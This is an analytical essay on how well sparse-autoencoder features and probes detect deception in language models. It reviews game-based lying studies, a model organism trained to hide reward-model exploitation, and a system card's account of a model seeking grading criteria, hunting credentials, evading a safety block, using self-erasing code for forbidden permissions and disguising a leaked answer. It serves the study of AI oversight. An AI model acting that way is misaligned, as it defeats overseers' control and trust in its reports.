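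The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the most successful version let each feature's direction move as long as its similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction with a similarity of exactly 0.8 can be the sum of a random part of length 0.8 and a learned part of length 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one type of SAE accounted for only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training, and fact editing also got clearly worse. So training does help, but a good label score is weak evidence that it has found the directions the model itself uses.

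Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they made by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the list. The fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, because they had found the most common directions. Real models may not combine directions in this way. Still, an SAE can evidently reproduce activations fairly well while having no feature for most of the rarer directions in them, so it is risky to conclude that a model lacks a concept because the SAE has no feature for it.

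### Whether there is one correct list of features

Even an SAE that found every common concept would produce only one of the possible lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the seed that sets the random starting values. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other run and counted the two as shared if they were similar enough.

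In lists of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. For the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a run had no match in any other. Features without a match had lower-scoring labels on average, but some had excellent ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the second run was a feature for single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second list might never have learned that the first feature was possible.

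These results undermine the kind claim. If one seed gives a "deception" feature and the next gives nothing like it, it is hard to argue that the feature marks a division that was already in the model. The results don't refute a use claim that has its own evidence, because changing a feature that appears in only one run can still affect the output.

A feature can also split into several when the list is longer. Templeton and colleagues' "San Francisco" feature became eleven features in their longest list. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this splitting with a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. The test predicts whether a word starts with a given letter, first from one feature and then from two. If the second feature sharply improves the prediction, the concept has split. In one SAE for Gemma 2, this happened for L but not for N.

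The same study measured absorption, in which a general feature does not fire because a more specific one fires instead. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L and another for "lion". Training penalises the total strength of the active features. If the direction of the "lion" feature already includes what words starting with L have in common, using that feature alone incurs a smaller penalty than using both, so the general feature never fires on "lion".

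*A is for Absorption* reports that longer and sparser lists had more absorption. Lengthening a list to capture missing concepts therefore also gives general features more exceptions, which their labels won't mention. An explainer sees only passages on which the feature fired, so it can't tell that the right description is "words starting with S, except short". The detection score is unlikely to reveal the problem either, since few random passages contain the exceptions. Absorption is worse for the kind claim than splitting. After a split, each new feature may still do what its narrower label suggests, but after absorption the general feature's label is wrong about particular cases, and the procedure doesn't reveal which ones.

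In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence against there being a right length for the list, at which it includes everything and each feature is as simple as possible. Adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the smaller one, which means that its list had left something out. When they trained another SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's features, they found that features on larger lists often break down into combinations of features from a smaller list. A researcher can still say that a model uses a certain feature from a certain list, but "the model's concept of San Francisco" means little without a reason to prefer one list over the others.

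### What defenders of SAEs can reply

Defenders have a good answer to the concern about seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each with a different seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the runs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

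Removing some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of spelling, capital letters and punctuation. Taken together, they also covered much the same region of the activations in every run, just as two people can describe positions in the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and south-east. On this evidence, SAEs differ mainly in features that have little effect on the model's predictions.

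This may not hold for larger models, since Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap in Llama 3 8B than in a small model. In GPT-2, the stable features also fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones, so a rare concept may be less likely to have a stable feature. A feature could also reappear because every SAE has the same biases. If the penalty on total strength favours "wait" over the rest of reasoning, it will do so whatever the seed. Stability shows that a feature is not an accident of one training run, but the label still needs to be tested separately.

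Defenders can also say that most of these results count against the scores rather than SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and call their work "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Better tests would solve part of the problem. For example, a discrimination score would expose labels that fit several features, and a search for counterexamples would find the coffins.

The strongest evidence that labels can be good enough comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the source of McCann's collection. People looked through the features that a classifier was using, judged which were irrelevant to its task and removed them. This worked significantly better than removing neurons in a similar way. Removing the features changed what the classifier did, which supports a use claim about them as a group. But people only had to sort the features into relevant and irrelevant. If a hundred features all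 deserve the label "plural nouns", someone who wants to remove plural nouns can remove all hundred without knowing how they differ.

Paulo and Belrose, and also Leask and colleagues, defend SAEs on similar grounds. They treat an SAE as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, and they say researchers should choose one that suits their task. This makes features practical kinds. That is enough for sorting features or finding ones worth a closer look, but not for an auditor who wants to infer from one inactive feature that a model is not deceiving anyone.

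## Features labelled "deception" put to the test

An auditor who wants to catch a model deceiving people has to decide what counts as deception. People use the word for lying to gain something and for concealing a fact, and they often extend it to playing a dishonest character, writing fiction about liars or discussing fraud. Some also say a chatbot "lied" when it made a mistake.

Definitions of deception are usually narrower, because they require a belief and an intention. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on detecting human lies, adopts a definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to convince someone of something the deceiver knows to be false. For AI systems, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically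 trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. It counts a model as having a belief to the extent that doing so helps predict the model's behaviour, which implies nothing about consciousness.

| Case | Does the model assert what it believes is false? | Is it trying to mislead its user? | Would a feature labelled from text samples be expected to fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying for gain | Yes | Yes | Only if the lie reads like text about deceit |
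| Concealment | Not necessarily | Yes | Rarely, because the important part is missing from the text |
| Role-play as a liar | Only in character | Usually not | Often, if the story makes the deceit obvious |
| Fiction about liars | No | No | Yes |
| Discussion of fraud | No | No | Yes |
| Honest error | No | No | No |

An explainer model can recognise deceit only if the passage reveals it, so the labelling procedure favours fiction and discussion. A good lie, such as "I checked the accounts and they are fine", looks just like an honest statement. Some feature might still respond to the conflict between that statement and what the model believes. But ordinary web text contains few examples of the model's own lies, so the explainer would probably label that feature as something else. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore have little to do with lying.

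Smith and colleagues also separate levels of deception, using a scheme from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, with no idea what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would stop on learning that the opponent had seen the cards. Smith and colleagues are interested in behaviour like the poker player's. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

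### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked deception features while models made plainly false statements. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have secret loyalties. The model reads an invented record of five rounds and learns that it is the leader of the Fascists, who win if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round it is the candidate, and two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

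DeLeeuw and colleagues report that all 38 models lied at least once. The most capable models always lied, while Grok 3 lied least often, in two of ten trials. These rates are rough because the researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and lost some records when a free hosting service closed. All six models tested on a version about snails and slugs also lied, so the political theme doesn't explain the result.

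Whether a statement in this game is a lie depends on the speaker's secret role. In a version with teams called "Truthers" and "Liars", DeLeeuw and colleagues count one model's statement that it is aligned with the Liars as an admission and another's "I am a Liar" as a deception. Presumably the classifications differ because the models had different roles, which a description of their words alone would not reveal.

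The researchers then examined SAE features in Gemma 2, chosen by searching the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The deception features were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts from another study, in which a simulated stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers.

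This would be expected if the features track deceit as a subject, since a candidate who falsely claims to be a Liberal talks about trust and openness, not betrayal. The secrecy feature may have fired because the game is full of hidden roles. Comparing its firing on honest speeches would help to settle this, but DeLeeuw and colleagues report no such comparison. The silence of the other features is plausible, but nobody has measured it properly. The paper gives no firing rates, and an appendix describes two of the silent features as "consistently flagged", though this may only mean that the keyword search kept finding them.

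For the steering experiments they used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE and steering tool from Goodfire. They tried more than 100 features, hand-picked for labels about deception, lying, identity and scheming, at settings from −1 to +1. The model kept falsely claiming to be a snail. It lied with the feature "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 and to +1, though the lie at +1 shows little because the model also lied without steering. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked on some subjects.

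There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but made the model's writing much less coherent. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Only one single feature made the model confess. It was labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", and turning it up produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.

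DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that deception may depend on computation spread too widely for single features to capture. The second explanation fits Mueller and colleagues' finding that even past tense is spread over many features, so suppressing one would leave the others working. The model might also counteract the steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stops mid-answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to its task while the steering continues. That study steered the model towards off-topic subjects, so its finding is only a possible explanation here.

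Alternatively, the model may not have been deceiving anyone. The players it misleads are fictional, and the user who told it to play "ruthlessly to win" knows its role. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this instruction rules out any conclusion about unprompted deception. If a feature tracked attempts to mislead the real user, it would correctly stay inactive during this game.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither, which they counted as refusal. Average SAE activations separated trades from refusals in plots for an 8B and a 70B model. They describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but making an illegal trade is not a lie. In the scenario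 they borrowed, the lie comes later, when a manager asks about the trade. The features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions". That is unsurprising if one group of responses contained orders for shares and the other did not.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used features from the same Llama model to study what models say about their own experience. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked what, if anything, the models were experiencing. The models described an experience in 66 to 100% of trials. With other prompts, all but one of them almost always denied having any.

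Berg and colleagues wanted to know whether models' reports of being conscious were role-play. They reasoned that if so, amplifying features for deception and role-play should make the reports more common. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four such features in Llama 3.3 70B and asked the model whether it was conscious, telling it to answer honestly. It said yes in 48 of 50 trials with the features suppressed, but in only 8 of 50 with them amplified.

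They write that, taken at face value, this implies that models may be role-playing their denials of experience rather than their affirmations. They don't claim that the models are conscious, but even their more modest conclusion depends on the feature labels. The experiment shows that certain directions change how often the model answers yes. Drawing a conclusion about honesty requires assuming that those directions control whether the model is being honest. If the features had been labelled "disclaimers by an AI assistant", the same results would have shown that suppressing disclaimers produces fewer disclaimers, and few people would have seen that as a discovery about honesty.

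Berg and colleagues have some evidence independent of the labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression scored higher in 28 of 29 categories. But the reported comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, so amplification could have caused most of the gap by making answers worse. A lower score also doesn't show that an intervention affected an honesty mechanism, since erasing the refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score too.

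Amplification may have introduced deceit as a subject in the model's answers. One published denial includes the sentence "My words are a fabrication of awareness", and another describes a machine built to maintain an illusion. A model might write this way if steering had pushed it to talk about trickery, whether or not it was being less honest. But these are selected examples, and most of the others are ordinary disclaimers.

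Developers also train models to deny being conscious, so suppressing the features might just weaken the effect of that training. Berg and colleagues checked whether suppression weakened training more generally by asking for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and it did not produce more of it. Suppression also produced no claims of experience after the control prompts, though it should have had some effect there if the features merely carried disclaimers. Perhaps the self-referential prompt already weakens the disclaimers and suppression removes what is left, but nobody has tested this.

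Steering could also make a model more inclined to say yes to anything. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steered models sometimes agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The rate peaked at 12 to 16%, compared with zero without steering. That is far below 96%, and a general disturbance would not explain why suppression and amplification had opposite effects. But steering could push a model towards "yes" in one direction and "no" in the other. Asking the steered model questions whose true answer is no, such as whether it has hands, would test for this.

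The most important missing comparison is with other features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, repeating the same steering on many random groups of the same size to see whether the deception group stands out. Berg and colleagues report no such control, and there appears to be no published replication.

DeLeeuw and colleagues provide the closest thing to a cross-check. Both teams steered a feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" in the same model with the same company's tool, so they very probably steered the same feature. If it controlled honesty in general, suppressing it should have made the slugs' leader more likely to confess, but it did not. Someone could reply that bluffing in a game is not dishonest in the relevant sense, but then "deception" in the label would have to exclude the most obvious lie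 that either team studied.

### Features named after the comparison that found them

Researchers can avoid existing labels by looking for features that differ between deceptive and honest answers, then naming the features after that comparison. James Hoffend, an independent researcher, did this with a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it. Anthropic's version, built on Llama 3.3 70B, had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal this when questioned.

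Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of answers, in which one answer concealed the behaviour and the other confessed it. The SAE had about 65,000 features, so more than 3,000 would have passed the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Hoffend therefore divided the threshold by the number of features, and 43 features still fired significantly more strongly on the concealing answers.

The two groups of answers differ in more than concealment, so the difference between them doesn't justify the name "concealment features". One feature was associated with stock phrases in which an AI describes itself, and another with praising a question before avoiding it. Both could easily fire on a polite assistant with nothing to hide. Hoffend also took the measurements while the model was processing finished answers from a dataset, without the questions that came before them, so the model itself was not concealing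 anything.

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend measured four features at three stages of the model's training, using the same answers each time. A positive number means the feature was stronger on the concealing answers.

| Feature | After documents about the flaws | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
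|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise, then avoidance) | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock AI self-description) | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Feature 57634 looked like a sign of concealment in the finished model, but that label would have been wrong at both earlier stages, when the feature was stronger on the confessions. The two features for avoiding questions became useful only after the last stage, which trained the model to avoid questions. Hoffend suggests that the model learned patterns of response rather than a calculated strategy. In a separate test, the model adapted its writing to a stated preference 80% of the time when told that the preference was that of reward models, 80% for peer reviewers and 78% for general readers. This is only weak support for Hoffend's suggestion, because following an openly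 stated preference involves no concealment.

Hoffend used a statistical test that ignores the pairing of the answers. This usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the mistake probably doesn't explain the 43 features. But the analysis included no interventions. To support the claim that the model uses these features, someone would have to remove them and see whether the model confessed.

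### What probes can detect

The most successful deception detectors are probes, which also start from a comparison. Their designers can choose a comparison that removes some of the differences in wording, then test the probe in situations that look nothing like its training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the standard recipe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

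1. Tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.
2. Under both instructions, supply the same factual statement as its answer, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the".
3. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe doesn't see whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Fit a classifier that uses the remaining activations to tell which instruction the model received.

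Researchers score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the 2025 probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). No deception-labelled feature in the studies above has come close to this score. The probe had learned from simple facts and pretended dishonesty, so it evidently learned something that generalized to more elaborate situations.

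This kind of probe does not work well on every dataset. Natarajan and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, where its average AUC was 0.69. It scored 0.98 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.52 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict facts they know, it scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive. Other researchers have found that such probes also flag harmless fiction and role-play.

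Natarajan and colleagues then wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies, evasion and partial truths. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in how well 2,000 probes performed, far more than the layer or the facts used in training. The best single probe raised the average AUC only to 0.72, while choosing the best type of deception for each test raised it to 0.80. They chose the types after seeing the results, and the best of many candidates will look good partly by luck, so 0.80 is an upper limit. Their tests on artificial data suggest that much of the gain is achievable when people know in advance which type to expect.

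This is evidence against the kind claim for deception, at least in Gemma 2 9B. If one mechanism produced every type of deception, one good probe should have done nearly as well as a specialised set. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on each test, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain enough information to separate the groups. But a probe trained on the test itself can use any difference between the groups, including features of the scenario unrelated to lying.

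*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, September 2026) compares instructed lies, which a prompt orders, with spontaneous lies, which a model tells because the situation gives it a reason to. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed ones with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed lies classified spontaneous ones with at most 89% accuracy. When the task also required distinguishing invention from omission, probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions. They still identified 99.5% of honest answers, so the errors were mostly lies classified as honest. Auditors would normally train probes on instructed lies, because these are easier to collect.

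The directions for the two settings had a similarity of 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. They clearly share something, but a similarity of 0.52 means that only about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Subtracting the direction from ordered inventions turned 97% of the model's unprompted inventions into honest answers. Random directions of the same size did so 35% of the time, so some of these lies were easy to disrupt, though the remaining difference is large. (The model rarely invented things unprompted, so the number of cases was small.)

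Luikham's result therefore supports a use claim, for which DeLeeuw and colleagues found almost no evidence. The results probably differ because Luikham derived the direction from the model's own contrasting behaviour rather than from descriptions of text, although the models and tasks also differed. However, Luikham got the best steering directions from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for unprompted lies reached only 53% accuracy. A direction that changes whether a model lies may therefore not be a good predictor of lying.

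### Why certain examples are so hard to find

Each of these scores depends on first sorting the answers into honest and deceptive ones. Luikham used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with a human on 82 to 85% of a sample. But this agreement shows only that the labels are consistent. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, and that this holds the field back more than a shortage of detection methods.

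In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed AI safety researchers. A detector that treated the answer as fiction would score lower on this test, even though it might be right. The probe's score of 0.37 on another part of MASK may therefore reflect bad labels as well as a bad probe.

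A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instruction had probably changed its belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake. By contrast, when the model was playing one of MASK's characters, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked.

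In other cases, the behaviour misleads someone but may be no more strategic than the dog's whining. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It might have planned this or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) examines a game in which a model advises another player and appears to mislead it. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended option B, so it seems to have preferred B without planning to mislead. When asked to explain itself, it said the outcome was better for it, even when its payoffs were the same for both options.

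That example also shows why a model's stated reasoning is imperfect evidence. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit plan to deceive is generally conclusive evidence of deception in current models. Such plans appeared in the Secret Agenda game, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that "since the system can't verify, you can lie". But a detector is most needed when a model writes nothing incriminating, and researchers who test one only on plans that models have written out can't tell whether it detects deception or just text about deceiving.

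Research on human lies has the same problem. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 25 years of attempts to detect lies in written or transcribed statements and found an average accuracy of 74%. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. More often, experimenters told people to lie or tell the truth and assumed that they had done so. Accuracy in these studies was about six percentage points higher than in the verifiable ones. If AI research follows the same pattern, probes will appear most accurate when tested on lies that models were instructed to tell.

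*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found that in most studies of strategic deception, researchers told models to pursue a deceptive goal or strongly guided them towards one. It rates the evidence that current systems deceive strategically as only "weakly plausible" overall.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether probes trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones, but they don't predict that the probes will fail. A company worried about one behaviour, such as a trading assistant hiding the reason for a trade, has an easier task. It can build test cases for that behaviour and choose a probe to match, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend. The probe would then be a useful alarm for that behaviour, though the company still wouldn't know whether it detects deception in general.

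Models that take actions may eventually provide better examples. If a coding agent edits a test so that it passes and then reports success, the record of the edit contradicts the report. This is stronger evidence than two conflicting sentences in a conversation. Researchers would still have to find out whether the agent was trying to mislead anyone or had only learned that such reports earn a reward. They could, for example, tell the agent that its reader has already seen the edit and check whether it still makes the false report.

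## How a name changes the conclusions people draw

Checking a coding agent that way takes work, but anyone can read a feature's label as soon as the feature fires. Psychologists have found that a name can make an explanation more convincing even when the name adds no information. A label such as "deception" may therefore lead people to conclude more than the evidence supports.

### Names that make explanations more satisfying

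In a play by Molière, a medical student tells his examiners that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud. He has only named the fact they asked him to explain. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether people find such answers satisfying.

The researchers recruited 160 American adults online, and each read about someone who had behaved oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Some readers learned that Randy tends to imitate other people and obey commands. Others learned that he has "Depathapy" and then read the same description. The researchers had made up the word, so readers could not have known anything about it beforehand.

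On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the explanation 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it. Those who saw the name also thought it more likely that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause (4.21 against 3.73) and that other people who had it would behave the same way (5.31 against 4.29). They blamed Randy and the other characters less, but this difference did not recur in later experiments. They were no more likely to think that experts recognised the disorder, so respect for medical authority doesn't seem to explain the result.

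In a second experiment, both versions described the tendency as a "condition", and the name still helped, with ratings of 4.39 and 3.58. In a third, both versions stated that the condition *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer made a reliable difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, so it adds nothing once they have been told that there is one. (Their table gives averages of 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it in the third experiment, which would still be a small advantage. But their statistical tests fit an average of about 4.3 without the name, so 3.74 is probably a misprint.)

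Other researchers have since replicated the basic effect and found that it persisted when people judged the explanation from memory a week later. Familiar names seem to have a stronger effect than new ones. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people rated explanations as less natural and less comprehensive when the label was not in common use in their community, even if it was just another name for the thing being explained.

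"Deception" is a very familiar label and, unlike "Depathapy", it carries some information, namely that the feature fires on text about deceit. The experiments suggest that readers will also infer a hidden cause without noticing. But none of the experiments tested readers of AI research, and all of Giffin and colleagues' stories concerned human behaviour. A direct test would be to show safety researchers the same record of a feature's firing, with either its label or only its number, and ask what they conclude about the model.

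The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed much the same exercise in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained of "wishful mnemonics", his term for names that describe what parts of a program are meant to do. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a famous program that in practice solved puzzles. He thought the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement.

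McDermott's programmers often chose their names before the program did anything, whereas a feature label at least summarises text that someone has looked at. But his test is easy to apply to features because each one already has a number. Writing "feature 57634 fired while the model wrote its report" instead of "the concealment feature fired" makes a reader ask what else the feature fires on.

### Reading a state of mind from a signal

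Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans. A researcher might know that fear activates a certain region, see the region active in a volunteer, and conclude that the volunteer is afraid. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack called this "reverse inference". It fails if many other things activate the region too. In 2006 he used a database of imaging experiments to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region associated with speech, indicates that someone is using language. He found that a researcher who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the person is using language should raise that chance only to about 69% after seeing activity there.

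Poldrack's calculation uses Bayes' rule. If D means that a transcript is deceptive and F means that the feature fires, then

P(D | F) = P(F | D) · P(D) / [P(F | D) · P(D) + P(F | not D) · P(not D)]

Here P(D | F) is the chance of deception given that the feature fired, and P(D) is the chance before anyone looked at the feature.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, 100 (1%) of them deceptive. The feature fires on 60% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 60 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so a transcript on which the feature fires has about an 11% chance (60/555) of being deceptive. The feature does not fire on the other 9,445 transcripts, 40 of which are deceptive, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only from 1% to about 0.4%.

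The first row of the table gives these results, and each of the other rows changes one of the three starting numbers.

| Chance beforehand | Fires on deceptive transcripts | Fires on the rest | Chance after firing | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 10.8% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1% | 86% | 0.40% |
| 50% | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

In the second row, the feature fires equally often on both kinds of transcript, so the auditor learns nothing from whether it fires. The deception features that stayed inactive during most of the lies in the Secret Hitler game may be close to this case. In the third row, cutting false alarms makes firing much more informative but leaves silence almost as uninformative as before. Silence is reassuring only if the feature rarely misses a lie. The last row is more like an incident investigation, where people already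 have good reason for suspicion and can reasonably treat a firing feature as confirmation.

To use the formula, the auditor needs to know how often the feature fires when the model itself is deceiving someone, and how often it fires in similar situations when the model is not. The usual labelling procedure provides neither rate, because it tests labels only on ordinary text.

### "Awareness" in Anthropic's system cards

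The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic's report on the model, uses feature labels as evidence of what the model was thinking when it misbehaved. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated pipeline then used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for these concepts, which is a better start than reading only the passages on which a feature fires most strongly.

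The researchers sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features activated more strongly than on 99% of a reference set. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

That filtering matters because the threshold lets through many false alarms. By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set. If 100 features fired independently, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of such transcripts would have at least one flag. (Real features overlap, so the share would be lower.)

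Anthropic also used an "activation verbalizer", an earlier version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The card warns that these descriptions may include made-up details, but treats a concept that appears in them consistently as solidly supported. The table covers the main episodes, all from early versions of Mythos Preview.

| What the model did | Labels of features that fired | What Anthropic concluded | Support besides the labels |
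|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the file system for the grading criteria | Strategic manipulation | The episode was worth flagging | The search commands |
| Emptied files that it had no tool to delete | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | The model represented what it was doing as morally wrong | None reported |
| Hunted for login credentials in a running program's memory | Security risks and data leaks; unsafe or risky code | It had some awareness that this was unsafe, but there was no clear evidence that it knew it was wrong | Verbalizer; steering |
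| Planned a way round a safety block | Policy violation; evasion; secrecy | It recognised the block as proper but saw its workaround as legitimate | Its written acknowledgement; verbalizer |
| Gained forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | Strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | It was covering up | Its own word "sneaky"; the code; verbalizer |
| Used an answer that it had seen by accident | Cheating; avoiding suspicion; theft rationalization | It hid the leak and half-knew that its excuse was poor | Its written reasoning; verbalizer |

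The evidence for concealment is strongest in the last row, and it would be strong even without the features. The model had the exact answer, widened its margin of error, and wrote that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The self-erasing code is a little less clear as evidence of concealment, because the model gave a plausible technical reason for it in a comment.

The interpretation of the "guilt and shame" episode depends almost entirely on the feature's label. A bug had left the model without a deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid solution to its task. Anthropic worried that training on the episode would teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". If the same feature fires about as often when a user has asked the model to overwrite files, its firing here is not evidence of a moral judgement.

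Anthropic also drew a conclusion from features that did not fire. The model had seen the leaked answer because it wrote a database query that was too broad, and no worrying features fired while it wrote the query. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the mistake was "genuinely accidental". That may well be right, since the model was working on an unrelated problem at the time. But the lack of firing supports this conclusion only if those features would have fired on a deliberate leak, and Anthropic does not report in the card how often they do.

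Steering provides the best evidence that any of these features does what its label suggests. In the hunt for credentials, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Weakening it also stopped the hunt, because the idea of looking in memory no longer came up and the model tried ordinary methods instead. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgement of it, and that the judgement outweighs the idea only when the feature is strong. If so, the feature firing at its ordinary strength might show that the model had represented the risky action, but not that it had judged the action to be wrong.

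The verbalizer's evidence is not fully independent of the SAE's, because both read activations from the same model, and those activations also reflect what is in the transcript. Both could respond to a plan that looks suspicious, however the model interpreted it. Their disagreement about the safety block was still useful. Secrecy features fired although the text did not mention secrecy, which suggests they were not just reacting to particular words. The verbalizer, however, described the model as dealing with a legitimate request. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion "but not that [the model] thinks circumvention is wrong".

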